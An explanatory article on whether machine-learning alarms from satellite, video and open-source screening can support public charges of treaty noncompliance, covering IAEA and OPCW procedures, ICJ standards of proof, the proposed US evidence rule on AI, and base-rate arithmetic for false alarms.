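# Machine-learning findings as evidence in allegations of treaty noncompliance

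## How does a suspicious signal become a public charge of breaking a treaty?

Governments and international inspectorates check whether states are complying with arms control and environmental treaties by collecting satellite images, surveillance video, seismic records, laboratory samples and published documents. They increasingly sort this material with machine learning, software that learns patterns from past examples. The software produces fairly modest outputs, such as a number that measures how unusual an image is or a label like "explosion", but a treaty dispute can end in sanctions or worse. The question is whether a model's output can support a public accusation that a state has broken a treaty, and what other evidence the accusation needs.

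A noncompliance finding is a formal judgement by a state or treaty body that a state has broken its obligations. A public charge is an open accusation by a government or treaty body that a state has broken a treaty. The two often come together, but a government can accuse a rival without a formal finding, or reach a finding and keep it classified.

### Monitoring, verification and judgement

Monitoring is the collection of data. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does some of the world's largest-scale monitoring through its safeguards, the inspections, accounting and analysis it uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) gives the agency's figures for 2025: nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, more than 2,800 commercial satellite images, nearly 1,000 samples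 and nearly 3,000 field verifications. The imagery has grown fastest. *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification* (Parada, Martindale and colleagues, 2024) reports that the agency bought 556 images in 2017 and 1,768 in 2023.

Verification compares the data with what a state has promised and declared. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes three streams of information that IAEA staff check against one another: what the state reports, what inspectors collect, and everything else, including open sources and tips from other states. The usual result is a routine annual conclusion about each state. For 2024, the agency drew conclusions for 175 of 190 states, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. Nobody accused the other 15 of a violation. They had an old form of agreement for countries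 with little nuclear material. IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) explains that this form suspends the agency's right to verify, leaving it with too little information to draw a conclusion.

The compliance judgement is partly political. At the IAEA, the 35 states on the Board of Governors make it, and inspectors have no vote. When the Board found Iran in noncompliance in June 2025, 19 members voted in favour, three voted against and 11 abstained. Governments on such a board weigh the technical record, but also whether a formal finding will bring the state back into compliance or lead it to leave the treaty.

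### How a score becomes an alarm

Suppose an inspectorate watches a nuclear research centre by satellite and compares each month's image with the previous one. Two kinds of model could do the initial screening.

One type of model produces an anomaly score, which measures how unusual an observation is compared with the data the model learned from. After training on years of ordinary satellite images, the model gives this month's pair of images 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1. A fresh excavation would raise the score, but so might a flood, heavy snow or a change of sensor on the satellite, and the score doesn't show which was the cause. The other type, a classifier, assigns an observation to a category, usually with a score. Here it might return "new building, 0.88", where the alternatives were "earthworks" and "no change". That is more informative, although the designers chose the categories in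 advance and the classifier has to assign every pair of images to one of them. "New building" is also only a physical description. Whether the building breaches a treaty depends on what it houses and what the state has declared about it.

Somebody must then set a threshold, the score an output must pass before a person reviews it. An output that passes is called an alarm. In the example used here, 10 of 1,000 pairs of images show nuclear construction that a state was required to declare but did not, and the other 990 show no such violation. The figures below are invented, but the pattern is general.

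| Threshold | Violations that raise an alarm | Missed violations | Innocent cases that raise an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9 | 1 | 99 |
| 0.9 | 6 | 4 | 10 |

The false-positive rate, the share of innocent cases that set off an alarm, is 10 per cent at the lower threshold and about 1 per cent at the higher one. Raising the threshold also lowers sensitivity, the share of real violations that set off an alarm, from 90 to 60 per cent. Analysts then make 89 fewer fruitless checks but miss three more violations. As long as some images of innocent activity score higher than some images of violations, no threshold can eliminate both false positives and missed violations. Only a better model or better data will improve the trade-off.

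The right threshold for an alarm depends on what happens after it. An inspectorate that is most worried about missing a hidden facility, and has analysts to review what the system flags, will set the threshold low and accept many false positives. This is sensible for choosing what to review, but an alarm from such a system is not meant to stand as evidence on its own. A government that cited an unreviewed alarm in a speech would be using it for a purpose the system's designers had not tuned it for.

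### The steps from alarm to charge

At the IAEA, the satellite alarm would go first to an analyst in the Department of Safeguards. The analyst would check whether snow or a sensor fault caused the alarm, then look at older images and the state's declarations. If the building were still unexplained, the case would go to the state evaluation group, the specialists who assess all the agency's information on one country. If the alarm threshold is set low, most alarms should go no further than the analyst.

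The agency then asks the state to explain the inconsistency. If the state has an additional protocol in force, the agency must give it a chance to do so before drawing any conclusion. These protocols widen the agency's access, and 144 states had one in force in June 2025. Many inconsistencies have ordinary explanations, such as a late declaration or a building with no nuclear purpose.

If the answer does not satisfy the agency, inspectors can request "complementary access" under the protocol, which allows visits to places outside the routine inspection plan. There they can take environmental samples, which laboratories search for traces of undeclared nuclear material. A second laboratory can measure a particle of enriched uranium again, and the particle, unlike a change score, bears directly on what went on in the building.

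The IAEA Director General reports unresolved issues to the agency's Board. *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (IAEA, 2026), the Director General's report on Iran dated 4 June, went to the Board and in parallel to the United Nations Security Council, as the Board had requested the previous November. The Board adopted a resolution on 10 June. When the Board finds noncompliance, the agency's statute requires it to call on the state to remedy the problem and to report the finding to all member states, the Security Council and the General Assembly. The formal finding and the public charge are then practically the same event, though individual governments may have made the accusation years earlier.

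A signal can also enter this process partway through. Parada and colleagues note that some IAEA investigations of undeclared activity began with information from third parties, which the agency assesses for itself before relying on it. If a member state's intelligence service had found the building with its own model, the agency might receive an image and a location without ever learning about the model or its threshold.

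Other treaties divide the work differently. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna runs a worldwide network of sensors for a treaty that has not entered into force. Some governments also publish their own judgements on compliance. The best known is the US State Department's annual report to Congress.

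| Step | IAEA | OPCW | CTBTO | US compliance report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm and analyst review | Department of Safeguards | Technical Secretariat, or a member state | International Data Centre, then member states' own experts | Intelligence agencies |
| Request for clarification | Agency staff | A member state, directly or through the Executive Council | A member state, directly or through the treaty's bodies, once in force | Diplomats |
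| Inspection | Agency inspectors | Secretariat inspectors, at a member's request | Inspectors, with the Executive Council's approval, once in force | Only where a treaty grants it |
| Report | Director General to the Board | Director General to the Executive Council | Inspection report to the Executive Council, once in force | State Department, with other agencies |
| Formal finding | Board of Governors | Executive Council or Conference of the States Parties | Member states, through the treaty's bodies once in force | The administration |
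| Public charge | The Board or member states | The Conference or member states | Member states | The published report |

The voting rules matter more than the table suggests. A member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state, and the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it, while an inspection under the test-ban treaty would need approval from at least 30 of the 51 members of that treaty's Executive Council. Yet no state requested a challenge inspection in the chemical convention's first quarter-century. Member states instead set up a special investigation team in 2018 to identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria, and in 2021, after the team reported, they suspended some of Syria's rights in the organisation.

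Of the treaty bodies, the CTBTO stops earliest in this process. Its data centre locates events and publishes their characteristics, but the treaty's drafters left it to member states to judge whether an event was a nuclear test. Any accusation based on CTBTO data therefore comes from a government.

A national compliance report involves the fewest independent parties. One government collects the data, often by national technical means (its own satellites, sensors and other monitoring systems, used without the other side's help). The same government judges the data, decides how much of the evidence to declassify, and announces the result. Its officials may be as careful as those in Vienna, but the accused state takes no part in the process, and no board of other governments has to vote. The officials also largely choose their own standard of proof, meaning how strong the evidence must be before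 a body will state a fact as established.

### Where machine learning is at work now

The known uses of machine learning come mostly at the start of this sequence. The IAEA's Open Source Information System searches the web for keywords about nuclear technology and takes in new material twice a day. According to Krawec, it tags each item by country and facility and adds an AI-generated ranking of how relevant the item is likely to be. Analysts then confirm or discard each entry and correct the tags, which takes them between five minutes and an hour a day. Because they spend so little time on this, the order in which items appear probably matters a good deal. An analyst can discard a false positive in a few seconds but may look too hastily at a relevant paper that was ranked low.

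Machine learning is further along in video review. Inspectors have traditionally had to review long stretches of uneventful footage. The IAEA reported in August 2025 that it had authorised deep-learning analysis of surveillance images at seven facilities in Canada and validated it for one in Japan. Researchers had trained such models to recognise spent-fuel casks being moved from cooling ponds to dry storage at Canadian-type reactors, and in tests the models found relevant activity far more accurately than the older motion detectors.

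European inspectors have a related tool. *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports that the number of events needing close manual review in six months fell from 700 to 11. The inspectors train the models themselves, with a separate small classifier for each camera and area of interest. The centre says the tool still spots everything that matters, but it gives no miss rate. The 98 per cent reduction does not prove this, because a tool that missed real events would also shorten the list.

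Newer systems let a reviewer search footage by typing a description. *FatCat* (Puyleart, Grimes and colleagues, 2026) describes a demonstration of one at a training exercise, where the software processed images overnight for discussion on the last day. The audience liked the text search, which is an encouraging sign of usability but doesn't show how accurate the search is.

Satellite imagery seems to be the least settled of the three uses. Parada and colleagues considered it one of the more achievable applications in the near term, mainly for detecting changes, as in the example above. They also noted a shortage of labelled images, because labelling takes expert time and there are few past examples of secret nuclear sites. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification*, a strategy document from January 2026, still lists better change detection across large volumes of data among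 the capabilities for which the agency wants outside help.

The CTBTO has its own long-standing automation: software compiles the first lists of seismic and other events, and analysts correct them.

### Who may draw the conclusion

In January 2025 the IAEA brought 30 outside AI experts to Vienna for a three-day workshop with its safeguards staff. The IAEA's summary, *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification*, credits AI with gains in sorting open sources and reviewing footage, but says it cannot replace the agency's analysts and inspectors "nor recommend safeguards conclusions". This rules out even a model that proposes a conclusion for a person to approve.

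The word "cannot" is ambiguous here. It might refer to what the technology is able to do, and the participants did list technical failings, including invented answers, opaque reasoning and a failure to tell correlation from causation. Those objections weaken as models improve. But the participants also insisted that humans control the agency's findings and conclusions. That requirement concerns who answers to an accused state for a judgement, so better software would not change it. The line became politically important later in 2025, when critics alleged that software from the American company Palantir had shaped the finding against Iran.

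The workshop's formula also leaves the model a good deal of influence. When a model picks 11 events out of 700, the inspector draws every conclusion, but the model's selection determines which events the inspector examines closely. This matters less for a public charge, because the clarification and inspection that follow can expose a false alarm. Those steps don't catch a violation that never raised an alarm, so the risk is mostly that the annual assurance that a state is in good standing will be wrong.

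The summary has limited authority as a statement of policy because a disclaimer makes the views in it the participants' responsibility, although the agency said it would draw on them in writing internal rules. The IAEA strategy of January 2026 went further with SGAi, an initiative to find uses for AI in safeguards and to ensure responsible use "through policies, procedures and governance". The strategy commits the department to having such policies but does not specify when a model's output may enter a state's file or how staff should record that it did. The agency was still inviting discussion of the subject in November 2026, when the *Scientific Programme* for its safeguards symposium included the oversight of AI tools throughout their working life.

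## What standard of proof must a charge meet?

The standard of proof for a charge of breaking a treaty depends on who is judging and what they have to decide. Four standards matter most for arms control, and their wording differs a good deal.

| Who judges | Wording | What the evidence must establish |
|---|---|---|
| International Court of Justice, for the gravest charges | "Fully conclusive" evidence | The state committed the breach |
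| OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team | "Reasonable grounds" to believe | A particular party used chemical weapons |
| IAEA Board of Governors | The agency is "not able to verify" that nobody diverted nuclear material | The agency lacks the assurance it needs |
| US State Department | "Violation" or "compliance concern" | Officials have determined that there was a breach, or have reason to believe there may have been one |

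None of these bodies has assigned a percentage to the wording of its standard. The IAEA's is also a different kind of rule from the others, because the Board can act on it without concluding that anyone cheated.

### "Fully conclusive" evidence

The International Court of Justice hears disputes between states, but only with their consent. It has never ruled on whether a state secretly built nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, but its judgments contain the fullest public reasoning on how much proof one state needs against another. The oldest of them dealt with a state that denied all knowledge of something dangerous found on its territory, a problem monitoring agencies would recognise.

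In October 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters. Britain argued in *The Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949) that two Yugoslav ships had laid the mines with Albania's connivance. Britain's main witness had seen mines being loaded onto those ships in a Yugoslav port a few days earlier. The judges held that this did not prove who laid the mines off Albania. They wrote that such a grave charge needed "a degree of certainty that has not been reached here".

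Britain won on a narrower claim, that Albania must have known about the minelaying. Albania kept a close watch on the channel, and the nearest mine lay only 500 metres from the shore. The court's own experts estimated that the work took at least two hours. In a test they ran on the coast on a moonless night, observers at a lookout post could see a blacked-out motor ship up to about 1,900 metres away. The judges accepted this indirect evidence because a state that controls its territory also controls most of the direct evidence, but they required the inferences to leave "no room for reasonable doubt".

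The judges also held that the minefield's presence in Albanian waters did not by itself make Albania responsible or shift the burden of proof, meaning the duty to persuade the court. But Albania did have to offer an explanation and could not simply plead ignorance. An unexplained building in a satellite image would probably be treated similarly under general international law. The accuser may ask the state to explain the building, and a poor answer may count against the state, but the accuser still has to prove its case.

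When Bosnia accused Serbia of genocide, it argued for the balance of probabilities because it was alleging a treaty breach, while Serbia wanted proof beyond reasonable doubt. The International Court of Justice (2007) required "fully conclusive" evidence that a state had committed genocide. It cited its 1949 Corfu Channel judgment, which had referred only to "conclusive evidence" and a degree of certainty. For the lesser claims, that Serbia had failed to prevent and punish genocide, the court required "a high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation". It held Serbia responsible for failing to prevent the massacre at Srebrenica but not for committing it.

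Bosnia bore the burden of proof even where Serbia held the documents. The court declined to order full copies of defence council records that Serbia had produced with passages blacked out. Bosnia also could not rely on a general pattern of atrocities to prove intent. According to the court's *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007* (2007), the pattern had to be one that "could only point to the existence of such intent". An accuser whose case is built from anomalies would find this test hard to meet. Ten unexplained changes at ten sites would not pass if each had a plausible innocent explanation.

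Scholars disagree about how many distinct standards the court applies. *Consistency in the ICJ’s Approach to the Standard of Proof* (2022) raises the possibility that "fully conclusive evidence" and some similar phrases are only different wordings of three basic standards. In a Lund University thesis, Bills contrasts the strict tests for grave allegations with more flexible ones elsewhere. If the gravity of a charge determines the standard, a charge of secretly making a bomb would need far stronger proof than a charge of declaring a building late, even where both rest on the same image.

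### "Reasonable grounds"

The OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team, which works on Syria, uses a lower standard, "reasonable grounds to believe". The team meets it when it has enough reliable and consistent information for an ordinarily prudent person to believe that something happened. In its first report, in April 2020, the team found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin and chlorine on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. Human rights commissions of inquiry commonly use the same standard. Like them, the team is not a court and does not decide criminal guilt.

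The Bosnian case illustrates the gap between this standard and "fully conclusive". Bosnia relied partly on early rulings of the UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, including international arrest warrants, which judges issued when they saw reasonable grounds to believe that the accused had committed a crime. The International Court of Justice gave such rulings no weight, because the tribunal had not yet made definitive findings. The Court pointed to the trial of the Bosnian Serb politician Momčilo Krajišnik. In August 2005, halfway through, the trial judges refused to throw out the genocide charge, since the prosecution's evidence could have supported a conviction. In September 2006, after hearing all the evidence, they acquitted him of genocide.

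The comparison is imperfect because the OPCW team investigates at length before it reports, whereas a judge issuing a warrant sees a case near its beginning. Still, a finding on reasonable grounds leaves more room for error than a final judgment does, and member states treated it as sufficient when they suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021. They could restore those rights later, which makes a lower standard easier to defend.

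### Violations and concerns

The U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) uses terms that let officials publish a suspicion without presenting it as a fact. It calls conduct a "violation" when the United States has determined that it is contrary to a state's obligations. It uses "compliance concern" when officials have reason to believe a state may have broken its obligations but are uncertain about the facts or the law and have made no determination. For political commitments that are not legally binding, it uses "adherence" instead of "compliance."

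The entry on Burma uses some of the department's most cautious wording. The department wrote that the evidence did not support a conclusion that Burma had violated the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 2024, but that it remained concerned about the country's secrecy over past nuclear work. In the North Korea entry, by contrast, the department plainly found a violation.

The definitions do not specify how much evidence turns a concern into a violation. The State Department decides, with the concurrence of the Director of National Intelligence, and may put some findings only in secret annexes. Critics with different views of arms control have complained about the resulting reports. Spring and Dodge (2012), in *Annual Compliance Report*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, called that year's edition "an exercise in ambiguity". The Federation of American Scientists' *The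 State Department’s Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* objected that the 2020 edition offered little evidence for its accusations. Readers can learn from the defined terms how sure officials are, but outsiders cannot judge whether that confidence is justified without seeing the evidence.

A classifier's alarm alone could support a "concern" at most, and even that seems too strong if no analyst has checked the image.

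### When missing assurance is enough

The IAEA's rules on the standard of proof have changed over time. Under the agency's safeguards system of the 1960s, reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), the agency could take action "in the event of any non-compliance by a State". That wording requires somebody to establish that the state did something wrong.

Paragraph 19 of the agency's 1972 model for comprehensive safeguards agreements (INFCIRC/153) added another ground. The Board may report a state to the Security Council, and take other measures under the agency's statute, if it finds that the agency is "not able to verify" that no nuclear material has gone to weapons. The Board must first consider how much assurance the inspections provided and give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it. The Board used this paragraph against North Korea in 1993, after the country refused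 inspectors access to two suspected waste sites. The Board's 2025 resolution on Iran also relied partly on a lack of assurance.

The IAEA does not have to show where missing nuclear material went, just as an auditor may refuse to sign the accounts of a company that cannot account for some of its money, without proving that anybody stole it. *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* (Alvira, 2026) points out that the aims of safeguards include detecting diversion "for purposes unknown", and that the agency need not prove that a secret weapons programme exists. Once the Board has found noncompliance, the state must correct the problem and restore confidence.

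This changes how much an unexplained anomaly matters. Suppose the satellite alarm at the nuclear research centre leads analysts to a new building that the state has not declared. The building is evidence of cheating only to the extent that it is more likely to be there if the state is cheating than if it is not. The difference may be small, because research centres often put up new buildings. But the building can still matter a great deal as a gap in assurance if the agency cannot reach its conclusion without knowing what is inside.

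If a state refuses to let inspectors in, a weak signal can become a serious case. By then the model's error rate hardly matters, because analysts have confirmed that the building exists and the dispute is about access.

The rule would be unfair if the agency applied it to raw scores. In the earlier example, a threshold of 0.5 produced 99 alarms about innocent activity. If the agency sent each alarm to the state, the state would have to prove its innocence 99 times, and the most closely monitored states would receive the most questions. A state can explain a building, a missing container or a shipment, but not a score of 0.94. If analysts cannot identify what caused the score, they have nothing specific to ask, and the state's silence should not count against it.

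An accuser also has to word the charge to match the finding. A finding that "the agency cannot verify that there was no diversion" describes what the agency knows and does not establish that the state diverted material. Alvira warns that outsiders can mistake a noncompliance finding for definitive proof of a clandestine weapons programme. This mistake is dangerous when governments are considering military action.

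A government making its own accusation cannot simply apply the IAEA's rule. States accepted the burden of providing assurance when they signed safeguards agreements, which also set up inspections and give them a chance to answer. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate, so a state accused under it may have no recognised way to provide that assurance.

### How courts weigh machines and images

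The International Court of Justice has no special rule for machine output. Its judges can consider almost any evidence and decide how much weight to give it. In the Bosnian case, they looked at whether a report came from a partisan or neutral source, how it was produced, and whether the other side disputed its contents. They also repeated an earlier warning about material from a single source or specially prepared for the case.

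Both warnings would apply to a classifier's label if the accusing government had built the model, fed it images from its own satellites and run it to support the charge. Routine data from the CTBTO would start in a better position because the organisation collects it daily for all its members, before any dispute arises.

The court has given more weight to experts who are independent and can be questioned. In the Corfu Channel case, it gave "great weight" to experts it had appointed itself, who had examined the site. In 2010, in a dispute over pulp mills, it criticised Argentina and Uruguay for having scientists speak as members of their legal teams rather than as expert witnesses, whom the other side could have questioned. For a machine-learning finding, someone who understands the model would have to answer questions about it.

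Satellite images have had mixed success as evidence. In 2015 Nicaragua offered satellite and aerial photographs to show that a channel it had dredged on disputed land followed a natural watercourse. The court found the images generally unclear, and the channels visible in them did not match the one Nicaragua had dredged. Images were more useful in the Srebrenica case, where they supported other evidence. The court drew substantial help from the UN Secretary-General's report on the massacre, which described how satellite photographs "later gave credence" to survivors' accounts. Investigators reached the sites in 1996 and found forensic evidence.

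The Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations, which the UN human rights office and the University of California, Berkeley published in 2020, sets out how investigators should collect and preserve online material so that a court could later use it. They should record where and when they found each item, keep an unaltered copy with a digital fingerprint to reveal tampering, and check the source as well as the content. The protocol does not set a standard of proof. An inspectorate whose software ranks documents should preserve the document itself and a record of how staff found it, because the ranking is not evidence that the document is true.

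### The proposed American rule on AI evidence

American federal judges have gone further and drafted a rule specifically for AI. The existing Rule 702 requires expert witnesses to show that their methods, including any AI tools, are reliable and were reliably applied. The difficulty arises when no expert testifies. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026) gives law professor Jeffrey Bellin's example that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit.

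The proposed Rule 707 would close this gap by holding machine output to the reliability tests that expert testimony must meet. The first version, which Law360 quoted, covered "machine-generated evidence", a term most commentators found too broad, but exempted "basic scientific instruments". In May 2026 the responsible committee narrowed the rule to artificial intelligence and dropped the exemption. Under the revised text, given in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), a party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system had reliably produced the evidence, and would have to give the other side reasonable notice. Other proof, such as convincing validation tests, could replace the expert only in exceptional circumstances.

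The committee's explanatory note is more useful for treaty work than the rule itself. It lists what a judge should examine:

- whether the training data represent the population in the case
- whether anyone has validated the system in sufficiently similar circumstances
- whether its records allow others to reproduce or audit the result
- whether independent evaluators and the opposing party have had access to it
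- whether the opposing party has learned enough about how and why it works

If nobody can explain how a system reached a result, the judge should usually exclude that result. The party offering it may still get it admitted if an expert explains how the system was trained and shows, for example through validation studies, that errors are rare. The note also warns of "function creep", the use of a system for purposes its makers did not intend. Citing a screening alarm as proof would be an example.

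Passing these tests would only allow a jury to consider the output. The jury would still have to decide whether all the evidence together met the standard for a verdict. Treaty bodies have no juries and need not follow American rules, but their staff could apply the same tests to a model before adding its output to a state's file.

The rule is not in force and may never be. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* traces it to an 8 to 1 vote in May 2025, with the Justice Department dissenting. Public comment closed in February 2026. Furman reports that the committee then decided not to publish its revised draft for further comment until technology experts had examined it. LCJ, a group of civil litigators, refers in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* to a symposium scheduled for October on whether the rule was necessary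 at all. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had already said that any version was more than three years from taking effect. By early November, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project.

### A political act with an audience

Governments can object that this courtroom practice does not bind them, and that a charge need only convince their own officials. A charge between states is a political act, and most accusations will never come before a judge. A government that waits for conclusive proof may give a cheater time to finish a weapon, and publishing the proof may expose the source. Treaty drafters also often left the decision to governments. Alvira notes that the IAEA's members have never tried to agree on a definition of noncompliance, presumably to leave themselves room for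 unusual cases.

The argument works well for decisions a government can carry out alone, such as pointing more satellites at a site or ending a research partnership, but it is much weaker when the government needs help. Sanctions depend on trading partners, and a Security Council resolution needs nine votes and no veto. Many of the governments concerned cannot see the accuser's intelligence, and some will lose money or risk retaliation if they act on it.

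The United States faced this problem in early 2026, when it accused China of secretly testing a nuclear weapon. TWZ's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges* noted that Washington had apparently given no further details and that the April 2025 compliance report had not mentioned such a test. On 23 February, according to the Associated Press' *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026), Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw presented what he called new, declassified details to a disarmament body in Geneva. No court had ordered him to produce evidence, but he was urging other countries to press China and Russia on disarmament.

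Allies may accept a secret model's score on trust, but a neutral government has little reason to. It will probably ask who produced the evidence, for what purpose, and whether anyone independent has confirmed it, as the judges in The Hague do. How much proof it demands will also depend on what it is asked to do. It might vote for an inspection because of an unexplained building, but it is unlikely to cut off trade over one.

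## How likely is cheating when a classifier raises an alarm?

A neutral government deciding whether to support a charge will want to know how likely it is that the accused state is cheating. A classifier's accuracy figures measure how often it raises an alarm at sites that are violating a treaty and how often at sites that are not. To work out the probability that a flagged site is in violation, the government also needs the base rate, which is the share of all examined sites, flagged or not, that are in violation.

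Suppose an inspectorate screens 10,000 sites, and 5 of them are violating the treaty. Its classifier has a sensitivity of 95 per cent and a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. On average, the results will look like this:

| | Violators | Innocent sites | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 4.75 | 99.95 | 104.7 |
| No alarm | 0.25 | 9,895.05 | 9,895.3 |

Fewer than 5 of the roughly 105 alarms are correct. The positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are real violations, is about 4.5 per cent. The classifier is much more reliable when it raises no alarm, since a site it does not flag has only about a 1 in 40,000 chance of being a violator.

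Doctors face the same problem when they screen for rare diseases. Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test that wrongly flags 1 per cent of healthy people. Someone who tests positive has only about a 9 per cent chance of being ill.

### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, gives the same answer without a table. The probability that a site is a violator and raises an alarm is the base rate times the sensitivity. The probability that it is innocent and raises an alarm is the share of innocent sites times the false-positive rate. Dividing the figure for violators by the figure for innocent sites gives the odds that a flagged site is a violator:

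posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds of a violation before the alarm, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the state is cheating than if it is not. For an alarm, it is the sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate, here 0.95 / 0.01 = 95. The prior odds are 5 to 9,995, or 1 to 1,999. Multiplying them by the likelihood ratio gives posterior odds of 95 to 1,999, or a probability of 4.5 per cent. This is about 90 times the probability before the alarm, but it is still low because that probability was only 0.05 per cent.

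For one alarm to give 95 per cent confidence of a violation, the posterior odds would have to be 19 to 1, which requires a likelihood ratio of 19 × 1,999, or about 38,000. At the same sensitivity, the false-positive rate would have to be about 1 in 40,000. Better sensitivity would hardly help, because a classifier that caught all five violators but still flagged 1 per cent of innocent sites would have a positive predictive value of 4.8 per cent.

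Some real searches are for even rarer targets. NTI's *Signals in the Noise* describes a two-year pilot project in which NTI, a group that works on nuclear risks, and the research organisation C4ADS looked for illicit nuclear trade in public data. Machine learning applied to more than four million trade records produced 50 new leads for further review. A model that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of those records would have produced about 40,000 false alarms. The leads were evidently useful, since the US government put at least ten entities identified by the project's methods on an export control list.

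The base rate also depends on how inspectors chose the sites. If tip-offs had narrowed the search to 20 sites, 5 of them in violation, the prior odds would be 1 to 3 and the same alarm would raise the probability of a violation to 97 per cent. A site that triggers an alarm is therefore far more likely to be in violation if it was already under suspicion for other reasons than if a model picked it out of thousands.

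### A second test

The inspectorate could run a second classifier on the 105 flagged sites, perhaps using thermal images. Suppose it is as accurate as the first and their errors are independent, meaning that an innocent site flagged by the first is no more likely than any other innocent site to be flagged by the second. The second classifier will then flag 4.5 of the 4.75 violators and only 1 of the 100 innocent sites. The probability that a site flagged twice is a violator rises to about 82 per cent. In the formula, the second flag multiplies the odds by 95 again.

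Treating the two tests as independent is a strong assumption, because innocent sites often raise alarms through features they share with illicit ones. A fertiliser plant might have the cooling equipment and heavy fencing that a model has learned to associate with uranium enrichment, and another model might well make the same mistake. The weight of a second alarm therefore depends on how often the second test flags innocent sites that the first has already flagged.

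| Share of the first test's false alarms that the second test repeats | Confidence after two alarms |
|---|---|
| 1 per cent (independent errors) | 82 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 31 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 8 per cent |
| 95 per cent | 4.5 per cent |

In the last row the second test flags the remaining innocent sites exactly as often as it flags violators, so it adds nothing.

The IAEA's safeguards glossary similarly distinguishes random measurement errors, which average out when inspectors repeat a measurement, from systematic errors, which stay the same each time. Two classifiers trained on the same pictures probably share many systematic errors, so their agreement can be weaker evidence than it seems.

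The same problem can arise between organisations. Suppose an intelligence service uses its own model to find a building in an image, then passes the image to an inspectorate. An environmental sample would give the inspectorate an independent check, but running a similar model on the same image would not. Snow could confuse both models, but it would not leave particles of enriched uranium in a sample.

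### Fifty-two looks

When an inspectorate checks its sites every week, each innocent site has 52 chances a year to trigger a false alarm. If the errors are independent from week to week, an innocent site has a 59 per cent chance (0.99 to the power of 52) of getting through the year without a false alarm, and a 41 per cent chance of triggering at least one. About 4,070 of the 9,995 innocent sites would do so.

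*Locating nuclear-powered submarines with antineutrinos* (2026), a study of particle detectors that would watch for passing submarines, gives a general formula for the chance of at least one false alarm. For N independent tests, each with a false-alarm probability p, that chance is 1 − (1 − p)^N. According to the study, even modest values of p can mean many false alerts in continuous operation.

A real violator would almost certainly also raise an alarm during the year. But if the inspectorate reports only that a site "raised an alarm this year", that description fits 5 violators and about 4,070 innocent sites, so the positive predictive value falls to roughly 0.1 per cent. If a hidden plant would have been visible all year, one alarm and 51 quiet weeks are strong evidence of innocence. They are much weaker evidence against a violation that lasted only a few days, such as moving equipment.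 Closer monitoring can also make activity appear to increase, as it did with satellite imagery of Iraq in 2002.

The usual remedy is a stricter threshold for each check. To keep an innocent site's chance of a false alarm to 1 per cent over the whole year, the inspectorate would need a weekly false-positive rate of about 1 in 5,200, and it would therefore miss more violations. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) proposes a way to detect tampering with radiation sensors used in arms control, and notes that a working version would need a correction of this kind.

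In practice, the classifier's weekly errors will not be fully independent. An innocent site with a permanent feature that confuses the classifier may trigger an alarm every week, while most other innocent sites never do. False alarms will then recur at a smaller number of sites, so a long run of alarms at one site is weaker evidence of cheating than it would be if the errors were independent.

### Why honest observers disagree

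The worked example assumes a known number of violating sites, 5 out of 10,000. In a real dispute nobody knows that number, and each government starts from its own prior, the probability it gave to a violation before the alarm.

Suppose two governments agree that an alarm has a likelihood ratio of 95. Before the alarm, one put the chance of a violation at 10 per cent, perhaps because the suspected state has cheated before, and the other put it at 0.1 per cent. After the alarm, they should put it at 91 per cent and 9 per cent respectively. Both have reasoned correctly from the same evidence, but they still disagree about whether a violation is likely.

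In *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, O'Neill (1991) argued that prior beliefs affected American arguments over Soviet compliance. An analyst who has long believed that the other side wants to keep a treaty needs strong evidence to change their mind, while one who already distrusts it needs very little. O'Neill did not consider this irrational prejudice, because a prior can come from experience of another government's aims and political culture.

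Governments can also agree on the probability of a violation and still disagree about whether to accuse. In O'Neill's account, a government should accuse when it expects a better result from accusing than from staying silent. It should therefore accuse when the odds of a violation exceed the harm of a false accusation divided by the harm of letting a real violation pass. A government that thinks a false accusation would be 19 times as harmful as missing a real violation needs 95 per cent confidence, while one that thinks the two mistakes are equally harmful needs only 50 per cent. This may be part of why courts demand more proof for graver charges, which do more harm when they are false.

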